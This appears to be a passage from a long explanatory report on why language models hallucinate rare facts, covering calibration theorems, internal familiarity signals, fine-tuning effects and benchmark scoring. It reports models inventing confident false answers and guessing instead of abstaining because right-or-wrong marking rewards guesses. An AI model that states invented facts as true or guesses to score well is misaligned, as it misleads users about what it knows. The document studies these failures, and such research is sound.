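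This is good evidence that a wrong answer doesn't prove a fact is absent. But the probe may not always be detecting a stored fact. It may partly respond to how well an answer fits the question, and in the Volvo example both right answers repeat a word from the question. The questions covered spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors listed in Wikidata. The study doesn't report how often the models had seen each fact, so it can't show how often a fact seen only once becomes hidden knowledge.

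Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, applied a related idea to 13 models, including closed ones whose internal states outsiders can't examine. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they gave the models the article's text up to the point where the answer appeared. They counted the fact as encoded if a model usually supplied the answer, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions, two in the original direction and two reversed.

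GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. The gap was widest for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and could directly recall 63% of those. For the most-viewed fifth, it had encoded 99.5% and could directly recall 85% of those.

The researchers conclude that when large models get rare facts wrong, they have usually stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. That seems right for facts from Wikipedia, but it is much less certain for facts that appeared only once in training. Even a rarely viewed Wikipedia article may appear in training many times, through repeated passes over the data, copies of the article and questions generated from it. The article's text could also help a model infer an answer, although the researchers tried to exclude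 guessable answers.

The same difference in exposure may explain why rewording the questions had no significant effect in this study, whereas training on a single wording was so damaging in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. Facts from Wikipedia had probably already appeared in the training data in several wordings.

Calderon and colleagues also found that the reversal curse is milder for these facts. GPT-5 directly recalled 83% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. The researchers take this to mean that models learn the association in both directions but have trouble retrieving it in one. Another possible explanation is that a multiple-choice question supplies the candidate names, so the model can go from each name to its description in the order it learned.

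### Whether reasoning recovers rare facts

Many assistants can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this can help them recall even facts that no one can deduce, such as a birthday. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models built for reasoning had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. It helped most with obscure subjects and reversed questions, and cut GPT-5's gap between forward and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

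In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by switching reasoning on and off in the same models. Part of the benefit came from extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy rose from 21% without reasoning to 26% on one set of questions, and from 46% to 55% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less. Filler of any length still did worse than real reasoning when they sampled up to 100 answers per question.

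The rest of the benefit came largely from recalling related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning switched off, the model gave a wrong name. With reasoning on, it listed the earlier kings and then answered correctly. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the prompt listed the earlier kings.

This can go wrong if the model invents the related facts. On one question set, 71% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 32% when at least one was false. Part of that difference arises because harder questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question.

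By default, models also don't reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling models to think step by step improves their recall of trivia, and that reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can improve it further.

A model has few related facts to draw on about a private person. If it has retained something from Wilma Tresk's obituary, it might first recall her town and her job, which would bring the prompt closer to the original text, as in Hubble's full-prefix tests. If it invents a town instead, the added detail may lead it towards someone else's birthday.

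## Why unseen facts lead a base model to invent answers

Many facts never reach the training data, including most private people's birthdays. A base model that was never trained on Wilma Tresk's obituary will still complete "Wilma Tresk was born on" with a date, because in ordinary text a date nearly always follows "was born on". The date will almost certainly be wrong. Researchers call a confident, plausible, but false answer like this a hallucination or, less often, a confabulation.

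Researchers can't list the facts missing from a dataset, but they can roughly estimate how often such facts come up by looking at singletons, the facts that appear in it only once. They have used this estimate to prove a minimum error rate for well-trained base models, which holds even if every training statement is true and the model can store them all.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose someone draws ten statements at random from a huge collection of birthday notices. Four are about Ann, three about Ben, and one each about Cal, Dee and Eve. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement will be about somebody who isn't in the sample. The Good-Turing estimate of it, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of items seen exactly once divided by the sample size. Cal, Dee and Eve each appear once, so the estimate here is 3/10.

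This works because each of the ten statements can be treated as a new one and compared with the other nine. The three about Cal, Dee and Eve would each have introduced someone new, since the other nine don't mention that person. The eleventh statement is in almost the same position as each of these ten, so it has about a 3 in 10 chance of being about someone new.

This estimate, the singleton rate, is the number of singletons divided by the number of statements, not the number of people. Three of the five people are singletons, but 3/5 would be a poor estimate because it gives Eve as much weight as Ann, who is far more likely to come up again. The difference between the two figures can be much larger, as in the earlier Zipf's law example, where half of the distinct facts were singletons but the next statement would have less than a 4% chance of giving a new fact.

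### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used the missing mass to work out how often a model must write false statements. Their result covers arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday, but not systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, because a model can learn the rule behind those. For simplicity, they assume that each training document contains at most one fact, all the facts are true, and the model writes documents without a prompt.

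The result also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to facts, regardless of wording. The facts that a calibrated model generates with a given probability must, on average, appear in real text with that same probability.

Real text keeps supplying facts that the training data lack, at a rate equal to the missing mass. A calibrated model therefore has to write unseen statements about that often. But Kalai and Vempala assume that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement likelier to be true than another, and false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Nearly all the unseen statements that the model writes are therefore false. With at least 99% probability,

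hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, for example, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it writes about.

### A version with questions and "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to prompts and to abstention, which means declining to answer. *Nature* published a revised version as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Its "arbitrary facts" model works as follows:

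- A source supplies prompts, such as "When is Wilma Tresk's birthday?", and some prompts come up far more often than others.
- Each prompt has a fixed set of possible answers, such as 365 dates. Chance alone decides which one is right, so no other fact gives a clue to it.
- The source responds with either the right answer or "I don't know", and both count as valid.
- The training data consist of N prompts with responses, and the test prompts come from the same source.

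A singleton here is a prompt that is answered exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N.

The proof links writing true answers to recognising them. Imagine a test that mixes equal numbers of valid responses from the source and randomly chosen wrong ones. The model's own probabilities can serve as a classifier, which accepts a response if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of wrong answers. For birthdays, the cutoff is 1/364. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it writes answers, err, satisfies

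err ≥ 2 × (share of the test that the classifier gets wrong) − max|V|/min|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid responses to a prompt, here two, and the maximum and minimum are taken over all prompts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the responses it accepts and the total that the source gives to those same responses.

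Both kinds of mistake in the test lead to false answers. If the classifier accepts a wrong date, the model writes that date with a probability above 1/364. If the classifier rejects the right date, the source gives that date much more often than the model does. A calibrated model gives the rejected responses the same total probability as the source does, so the probability missing from the right date has to go to wrong answers.

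For a fact that never appeared in training, the classifier does no better than a coin toss. The training data contain no information about the right date, so we can imagine someone choosing it at random after training ends. Suppose the classifier accepts a share q of all dates. It then rejects the right date with probability 1 − q and accepts a random wrong date with probability q. Half of the test items are valid and half are wrong, so the average error is (1 − q + q)/2 = 1/2, whatever q is. Doubling this gives 1, so prompts about unseen facts count in full towards the bound. Together they add up to the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. With at least 99% probability,

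err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

### The bound in numbers

Suppose the singleton rate is 0.2 and each birthday has 364 wrong dates, so 2/min|E| is about 0.005. The third term, which allows for chance in the sample, shrinks as the training data grow. Kalai and colleagues also prove that one calibrated learner keeps its error rate below sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N, again with at least 99% probability.

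| Training statements | Allowance for chance | Minimum error of any learner | Maximum error of the best learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.33 | no guarantee | 0.24 |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.08 − δ | 0.21 |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.19 − δ | 0.20 |

With a billion statements, the two limits are almost equal. The figure at a million statements is lower because Kalai and colleagues round several terms up in the proof to get a simpler formula. Their unrounded terms give about 0.16 − δ, so the lower figure doesn't mean that less data leads to fewer errors.

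### The forced errors fall on facts never seen

Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem by noting that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The theorem still allows a model to correctly recall every fact that appeared once, as the learner behind the upper bound does.

That learner memorises every answer in its training data, including those stated only once, as the accurate learner in Feldman's theorem must. When a prompt has no answer in the data, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the source does and otherwise picks a date at random. All its errors therefore concern facts missing from its training data. Trained on the ten birthday notices, it would give the right date for Cal, Dee and Eve but would have to guess for a sixth person. If Wilma Tresk's obituary is in the data, the learner gives her birthday correctly,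 and her obituary is only a sign that other people's obituaries are missing.

The 20% also refers to statements, not distinct people. The error rate is an average over prompts from the source, where famous people come up often, so it is not the chance of error on a question about a little-known person.

Real models also fail to store or recall some of the facts they saw, which adds to these unavoidable errors. Suppose a million training statements include 200,000 people mentioned once and 60,000 mentioned twice. The missing mass, the share of future questions about people never mentioned, is then about 20%. People mentioned exactly once account for about 2 × 60,000/1,000,000, or 12%, of future questions, by an extension of the Good-Turing method. The ideal learner answers all of that 12% correctly. A model that recalled the answers to only a tenth of those questions and guessed the rest would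 have an error rate of about 31%, even if it made no mistakes about anyone mentioned more often.

### Why training leads to calibration

The usual training objective tends to produce calibration. Suppose a model gives its accepted responses more total probability than the source does. Lowering all of those probabilities by the same small proportion, and raising the rest to compensate, would reduce the average loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the absolute value of the loss's slope under this adjustment. If training has reached a point where no small change lowers the loss, δ should be close to zero.

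A model could avoid the errors by giving up calibration. For example, it could answer correctly about everyone in its training data and output "I don't know" about everyone else, even though the source always gives a date. This model would never make a false statement. Its δ would equal the missing mass, so the theorem would no longer imply any errors. Ordinary pretraining discourages this behaviour, because if the text always gives a date after "was born on", a model that assigns most of its probability to "I don't know" there has a very high loss.

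Adding "I don't know" answers to the training data doesn't solve the problem either. The model would learn how often writers give that answer, but writers give it when they lack a fact themselves, and they may know plenty of birthdays that aren't in the model's training data.

### Tests of the relation

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested Kalai and Vempala's bound on models simple enough that they could calculate every probability. They took 20,000 film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They made some records more common than others and drew 5,000 at random, with repeats, as training data. They then trained bigram models, which choose each item in a record using only the item before it, and had each model generate 5,000 records. They counted a generated record as a hallucination if it matched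 none of the original 20,000.

When a few films were far more common than the rest, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to 45% as the singleton rate rose from 0% to 80%. At the top of that range, the hallucination rate was 35 percentage points below the singleton rate. The theorem's 7/√n term accounts for about 10 of those points, so if the theorem's assumptions held, the models must have been badly miscalibrated. When film frequencies followed a bell curve, the singleton rate stayed between 70% and 90% and was much less closely related to the hallucination rate.

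Miao and Kearns also made the models less calibrated on purpose by counting some of the 5,000 training records twice, starting with 312. The models had seen the same facts, but hallucinations fell by as much as 50%, with the largest drops where singletons were common. The effect disappeared when they counted all 5,000 records twice, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged. Miao and Kearns suggest that developers could reduce hallucination by reintroducing selected duplicates during post-training.

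This only weakly supports that proposal. The models wrote records freely, so they could improve their scores by repeating the duplicated films more often. That wouldn't help a model answer a question about a film it had never seen. Bigram models also make errors that have nothing to do with missing facts. They choose the year from the genre alone, so they can give a film the wrong year even after seeing the right one.

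In another test, Miao and Kearns gave Gemini prompts that each contained more than 1,000 invented statements and checked the statements it generated. Over 100 rounds, hallucinations became more common as the singleton rate rose from 10% to 90%, though they again found no relation when frequencies followed a bell curve. The pattern therefore isn't limited to bigram models, but Gemini was continuing a list in its prompt, so the test provides little evidence about facts learned in pretraining. Miao and Kearns didn't train a large language model on data with a known singleton rate in either experiment.

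### How well the premises fit real models

Birthdays suit the theorem because nothing else predicts them and each has many wrong answers. Other facts, such as a paper's authors, may be partly guessable from clues like the paper's subject, in which case a model can make fewer errors than the bound requires. The bound also guarantees nothing for yes-or-no questions, because they have only one wrong answer, which makes the term 2/|E| equal to 2.

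*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) replaces Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In science, known results make some new claims much more plausible than others. If each plausible claim has a probability between α and β of being true, a model that writes such claims should produce between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) discoveries (true claims) for every hallucination (false claim). When α and β are both 1/2, it should produce equal numbers of each.

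Researchers trained models to propose materials and changes to DNA sequences, using datasets with different singleton rates. The test answers were newer than the models' original training data. Models trained on data with more singletons found more of the right answers, so unseen statements can include useful discoveries as well as errors. A model is unlikely to discover a stranger's birthday this way, since no pattern in other people's birthdays makes one date more plausible than another.

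The theorem also assumes each fact has only one wording, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when there are several. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest the difference could be large. A model that has learned a fact in only one wording can do as badly on questions about that fact as on questions about facts it never saw.

A bigger problem is that users' questions don't come from the same source as the training text. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume they do, and expect higher error rates when the assumption fails. If people ask about private individuals who aren't in the data, nearly all the model's guesses will indeed be wrong, however low its singleton rate is. But the error rate can also be far below the singleton rate if people ask mostly about celebrities.

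Developers also change how often each fact appears by removing duplicates and repeating pages they consider good. If they kept exactly one statement of each fact, the singleton rate would be 100%, and if they then used each statement twice, it would fall to zero. The model would have seen the same facts either way, so the missing mass would be unchanged. The Good-Turing estimate therefore requires counts from a random sample of the source, taken before this editing.

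Scholarly references show how hard it is to judge from outside which facts are missing from a model's training data. Kalai and Vempala argue that few references should be singletons, because even papers that nobody cites appear on authors' web pages and in several indexes. They conclude that missing facts don't explain why models so often invent references, and suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause. Kalai and colleagues also point to how a model represents what it has read, which is less reliable than a database of titles. But Zhong and colleagues' searches of open training corpora suggest that many little-cited papers never appear in training data, so missing facts may explain more of the invented references than Kalai and Vempala thought.

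Evidence for calibration is also incomplete. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, but the tests used multiple-choice questions, and good calibration on those doesn't guarantee good calibration in free-form text. The argument about the slope of the loss concerns new text from the source. A model trained repeatedly on the same text can keep lowering its loss on that text while becoming less calibrated on new text. Uzunoglu and colleagues found that repeated training increased calibration error and weakened the link between singletons and discoveries.

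For these reasons, the theorem applies better to base models than to assistants. Kalai and colleagues stress that not every language model has to hallucinate, and they blame much of assistants' guessing on tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

### Whether giving up calibration is enough

A miscalibrated model can avoid the errors but won't necessarily do so. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, looked for a simpler condition that leads to hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's setting. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it writes a statement absent from its training data. All the training statements are true, so a model can hallucinate only by innovating. They prove that a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated.

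Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of possible statements that the training data lack. If every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, that likelihood is at most K/|U|. For any γ between K/|U| and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − γ:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(γ|U|))

For example, suppose K/|U| is one in a million. Setting γ to 0.01 then gives at least a 99% probability that at least 99.99% of the model's innovation rate comes from false statements. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training data grow, so it doesn't rule out that enough data would end hallucination. The new bound does rule this out for any model that keeps writing unseen statements at the same rate.

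Das and Srivastava also derive a minimum hallucination rate from the missing mass, but they divide the missing mass by K + 1, so with a billion possible facts the minimum is close to zero. Their framework has no prompts and treats any statement that the source could not produce as false, so it doesn't cover a model that abstains when asked an unfamiliar question.

The experiment tested whether generated texts could be customer reviews, which is only loosely related to factual errors because a text can read like a review and still be false. It used models that predict each word from the previous one to six words, trained on 2,350 reviews. The researchers and four language models judged each generated text, and the innovation rate closely matched the share of texts that failed.

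### Errors when every fact was seen

All of these theorems attribute errors to facts that the model hasn't seen. Guo and Li (2026) show in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that limited memory can also produce confident errors, even when the training data contains every true fact. In their setting, a model reads a list of random facts and then rates its confidence that a given claim is on the list. Claims not on the list count as false, so the model never has to guess about unseen truths.

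A simple way to save memory is to store a short code for each fact instead of the fact itself. If each code has 10 bits, there are 1,024 possible codes, and a false claim has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching a given fact's code. A Bloom filter, a related method for checking whether an item is on a list, never misses an item on the list but sometimes accepts one that isn't.

Guo and Li prove that the best strategy has the same kind of error when true facts are a tiny share of all plausible claims. They score confidence with the same logarithmic loss that language models use in training. For a given amount of memory, the lowest loss comes from giving every true fact the same high confidence. Most false claims get a confidence of zero, but a fraction q get exactly the same high confidence as the facts. The memory needed per fact is

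log₂(1/q) bits

With 10 bits of memory per fact, the model accepts about 1 in 1,000 false claims. If a million facts are scattered among a trillion plausible claims, it accepts about a billion false ones. Storing the facts exactly would take about 21 bits each. No confidence threshold can remove the false claims without also removing facts. Other strategies accept fewer false claims, but with the same amount of memory they also reject more true ones.

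Kalai and colleagues' theorem allows a model to avoid errors by answering only when it has seen the fact and abstaining otherwise. But the model then has to tell the facts it has seen from those it hasn't, and Guo and Li's result shows that this also takes memory. More memory would reduce the errors that come from confusing the two, but it wouldn't let a model recall a birthday that its training data never gave.

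To test the theory, Guo and Li trained small transformers, with about 9,000 to 33,000 parameters, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models gave some strings outside the list confidence scores as high as those for strings on it, as the theory predicts. The mid-sized models stored about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. Guo and Li also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on lists of 10,000 random ID numbers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. In those 12 runs, the model stored 14 to 22% more information than the minimum.

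These experiments support the theorem for models trained to label strings as true or false, but they don't show how far the theorem explains the false answers a base model writes. Unlike real models, Guo and Li's optimal model recalls every fact it has seen. Large models also seem to have plenty of memory for birthdays, though Guo and Li point out that a model may use much less memory for arbitrary facts than its size suggests.

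## Why assistants guess about rare facts instead of abstaining

Pretraining does little to teach a model to abstain, but post-training can. An assistant that can't recall Wilma Tresk's birthday could answer "I don't know", as assistants sometimes do with such questions. To abstain reliably, a model needs an internal signal that it lacks the fact, and training has to link that signal to declining.

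### An internal sign of familiarity

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked inside two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 for a sign of whether the model knows an entity. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal state into a sum of directions, with only a few of the many possible directions active at once. A direction often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as the sentiment of a text.

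The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In the middle layers, some directions were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated a known-entity direction, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-entity one.

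These directions also affect whether the model declines to answer. The researchers asked the assistant version of the smallest model (2 billion parameters) 100 questions about unknown entities. It declined almost every time when they strengthened the unknown-entity direction, and much less often when they removed that direction from its weights. Strengthening the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

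The researchers found the directions in the base model, so the sign seems to arise in pretraining, and post-training then uses it. The sign also affects recall. Strengthening the unknown-entity direction made later layers attend less to the name, from which they normally retrieve the requested fact.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Whenever a user asks a question, a group of internal features that leads the model to decline is active by default. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress this default and allow an answer. Michael Batkin was an unfamiliar name, and the model declined to say which sport he plays. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it answered that he plays chess.

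The researchers had to change the features' activity a lot to get these effects, and activating the "unknown name" features didn't stop the model from naming Michael Jordan's sport. So the features they found are probably only part of the mechanism.

### Names that a model half knows

A model's default of declining to answer can fail when it recognises a name but knows little else about the person. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. The model's "known entity" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined instead. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about a less well-known researcher.

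A person mentioned once in the training data is probably close to this borderline. The assistant should decline if one exposure leaves the name almost as unfamiliar as an invented one, but if the name becomes familiar enough to suppress its default of declining, it will answer even though it has retained too little to give the right date. Other documents can make a wrong answer more likely. For example, a dozen sets of school-board minutes would make Wilma Tresk's name more familiar without giving her birthday. None of these experiments tested people known to appear exactly once, so where such people fall is a guess.

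Language models' internal signals of familiarity seem to be a poor measure of how rare a real name is. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) used probes to estimate familiarity from models' internal states. The probes separated real entities from invented ones in every model family tested, but in Gemma 4 and Qwen3 their scores had a rank correlation of at most 0.11 with the popularity of real entities. In models adapted to Polish, the correlation was 0.28 to 0.57.

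A model may not abstain even when it has a clear internal signal that a name is unfamiliar. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that a probe could separate famous names from invented ones almost perfectly in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Yet among the Bielik models, only the largest, with 11 billion parameters, ever declined to answer, and it did so only twice. The prompt's request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged abstention, but the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 often declined when given the same prompts. It declined in all five attempts for 24 of 42 invented athletes, 28 of 42 real but obscure ones and 7 of 42 well-known ones.

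Brzezinka could lower that Gemma model's refusal rate from 73% to zero for unknown entities, and raise it from 24% to 100% for well-known ones, by adjusting a single direction in the model. This is good evidence that recognising a name and declining to answer are separate steps, and that training can make the link between them stronger or weaker.

Wrong answers about rare facts may be harder to detect when the facts concern famous people rather than obscure ones. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), some wrong answers produce internal states much like those of correct recall. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, these errors mostly concerned popular subjects and were rare for the least popular ones.

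### Why common facts displace rare ones

When an assistant guesses about a rare fact, it often gives an answer that is correct for something better known. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote the paper *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. The model answered Kaplan, who wrote a much more famous paper about scaling laws. The researchers call this knowledge overshadowing.

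To measure it, they trained models on pairs of artificial statements that shared most of their tokens but had different endings. One version appeared 2 to 100 times as often as the other. They then calculated

R = P(common ending | rare prompt) / P(common ending | common prompt)

R is 0 if the model never gives the common ending to the rare prompt, and 1 if it gives that ending equally often to both prompts, as if it had ignored the words that distinguish them. R rose linearly with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, so going from 2:1 to 20:1 added about as much as going from 5:1 to 50:1. It also rose when the distinguishing words made up a smaller part of the prompt. Only the name distinguishes a question about Wilma Tresk's birthday from the same question about anyone else.

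R also rose with model size, which seems to conflict with the evidence that larger models recall more rare facts. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their data more and so blur rare facts into common ones. But the result comes from small artificial datasets that differ greatly from ordinary pretraining data, so the studies of released models are better evidence about real facts.

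The researchers also developed a way to counteract overshadowing when the model answers. It runs the prompt with and without the distinguishing words, then favours answers that those words make more likely:

score = log p(answer | full prompt) − log p(answer | prompt with those words masked)

In the earlier invented example, the model gives 1 January the same probability for any stranger, so Wilma Tresk's name doesn't raise it and its score is 0. Just after the exposure, 9 March has a score of about 1.3, so the method would choose the right date even though the model gives 1 January twice the probability. Once nine-tenths of the gain has faded, the score for 9 March is only 0.13, and some wrong date could easily score higher because her name overlaps with other people's names.

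On one of the researchers' own test sets, the method raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 21% to 47%. The researchers didn't test it on facts that appeared only once in a model's training data.

### How fine-tuning can teach a model to guess

Post-training usually includes fine-tuning on example questions with good answers. Some of those answers contain facts the model never learned in pretraining. Many researchers suspected that training on these examples teaches a model to state things it has no basis for.

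In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They used ten different prompts to collect 170 answers to each question, and classed a fact as unknown if none was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned few of them, they did little harm. With 50 passes, it learned them all and did worse on other questions. A straight-line formula fitted the results well:

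accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model had learned, each divided by the dataset size. The harm also extended to question types absent from the fine-tuning data, though the coefficient of U was only −3.0 there.

In the most extreme case, the researchers fine-tuned the model only on unknown facts, then tested it on facts the base model had reliably gotten right. Accuracy was 96% when training stopped early and 56% after 50 passes through the training data, so longer training on unknown facts also made the model get familiar facts wrong.

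This guessing has at least two possible explanations. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a general habit of answering without relying on what it knows. They cite a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, which found that a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions imitate the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning. On this view, confident answers to unfamiliar examples teach the model to guess confidently. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence from earlier work that newly learned answers also become more likely in unrelated contexts, so some of the errors may be recently learned answers given to the wrong questions.

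If models imitate the answers they saw for unfamiliar questions, training could use "I don't know" as the answer to those questions. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which half of the facts were unknown to the model. The percentages below are for the early-stopped models and are calculated from the published accuracy and response rates.

| Training answer for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined |
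|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36% | 22% | 41% |

The change lowered the share of wrong answers by 35 percentage points, but it also lowered the share of right answers by 7 points. Accuracy on the questions the model did answer also stopped falling with longer training. The result is promising, but it comes from one model and short factual questions.

Developers have adopted similar methods. Google's report on Gemma 2 describes including examples that encourage refusals, and Llama 3's developers kept their fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining. A fact seen once may leave a trace so weak that the model doesn't produce the fact in 170 attempts. Training the model to decline questions about such facts would prevent many wrong answers, but it could also make those traces harder to recover.

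### What reinforcement learning rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Whether this encourages guessing depends on how the program scores a refusal to answer.

CorVer, a method from *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), bases part of the reward on how often a subject and an object extracted from each sentence appear close together in Wikipedia. The sentence's reward is −0.2 for no matches, −0.1 for 1 to 4, zero for 5 to 19 and +0.1 for 20 or more. In a hand check of 700 sentences, 24% of those with no matches were correct, compared with 81% of those with at least 20.

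Training with CorVer improved the accuracy of six models on all five question sets. The average gain was about 8 points on PopQA but only 2 on SimpleQA, which has harder questions. The models had no access to the counts when they answered, so any improvement had to come from their parameters.

The reward can't help a model distinguish a true rare fact from an invented one. If Wikipedia never mentions Wilma Tresk, a sentence giving her real birthday gets the same −0.2 as one giving a wrong date. An "I don't know" usually avoids that penalty because it contains no subject and object to count. But Fan and colleagues also score the final answer, where a refusal scores the same as an error and a lucky guess gets a reward.

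Another method, KnowRL, is meant to teach models to recognise what they don't know and abstain. Fan and colleagues found that training Qwen3-4B longer with KnowRL led to more refusals without improving accuracy. The KnowRL version averaged 21% correct on the five question sets, compared with 29% for the original model. These scores count only right answers, so they don't show how many errors the refusals prevented.

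### Why right-or-wrong marking favours a guess

Most tests of language models favor guessing over abstaining because they give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while declining to answer scores 0. A random guess at a birthday gains only 1/365 of a point on average, but a wrong guess loses nothing. Kalai and colleagues asked a widely used chatbot for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong.

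Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave a little credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a factual error. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods. The researchers argue that this reliance on scores keeps guessing common even though techniques to reduce it exist.

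A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If an error costs L points and declining scores 0, the expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses points. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Penalties of 3 and 9 points raise the threshold to 75% and 90%. If the model's best guess at an arbitrary birthday has a 1 in 50 chance of being right, declining is the better choice at any penalty above 1/49 of a point, provided the model can estimate its own chances.

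Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects how useful a method for reducing errors appears. They gave four models the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. In this method, a model answers each question twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the results when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The error figures were calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty for wrong answers.

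| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut errors in all four models, by about two-thirds in three of them. But it also removed some right answers, so all four would score lower with the check on a leaderboard that counts only accuracy.

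The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each prompt, an approach they call an open rubric. The models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, and the check improved their scores at every penalty. With a penalty of 1, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. With no penalty, the check selected the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, so the small gains came from the second attempt.

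Stating the rule didn't stop the models from guessing too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

The experiment shows that common tests can make a useful method look harmful. It is weaker evidence that those tests cause assistants to guess, because the researchers didn't train any models under different marking schemes.

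### How often models guess when they can't answer

Two models can have similar accuracy but behave very differently when they don't know an answer. Kalai and colleagues also ran two smaller OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97% |

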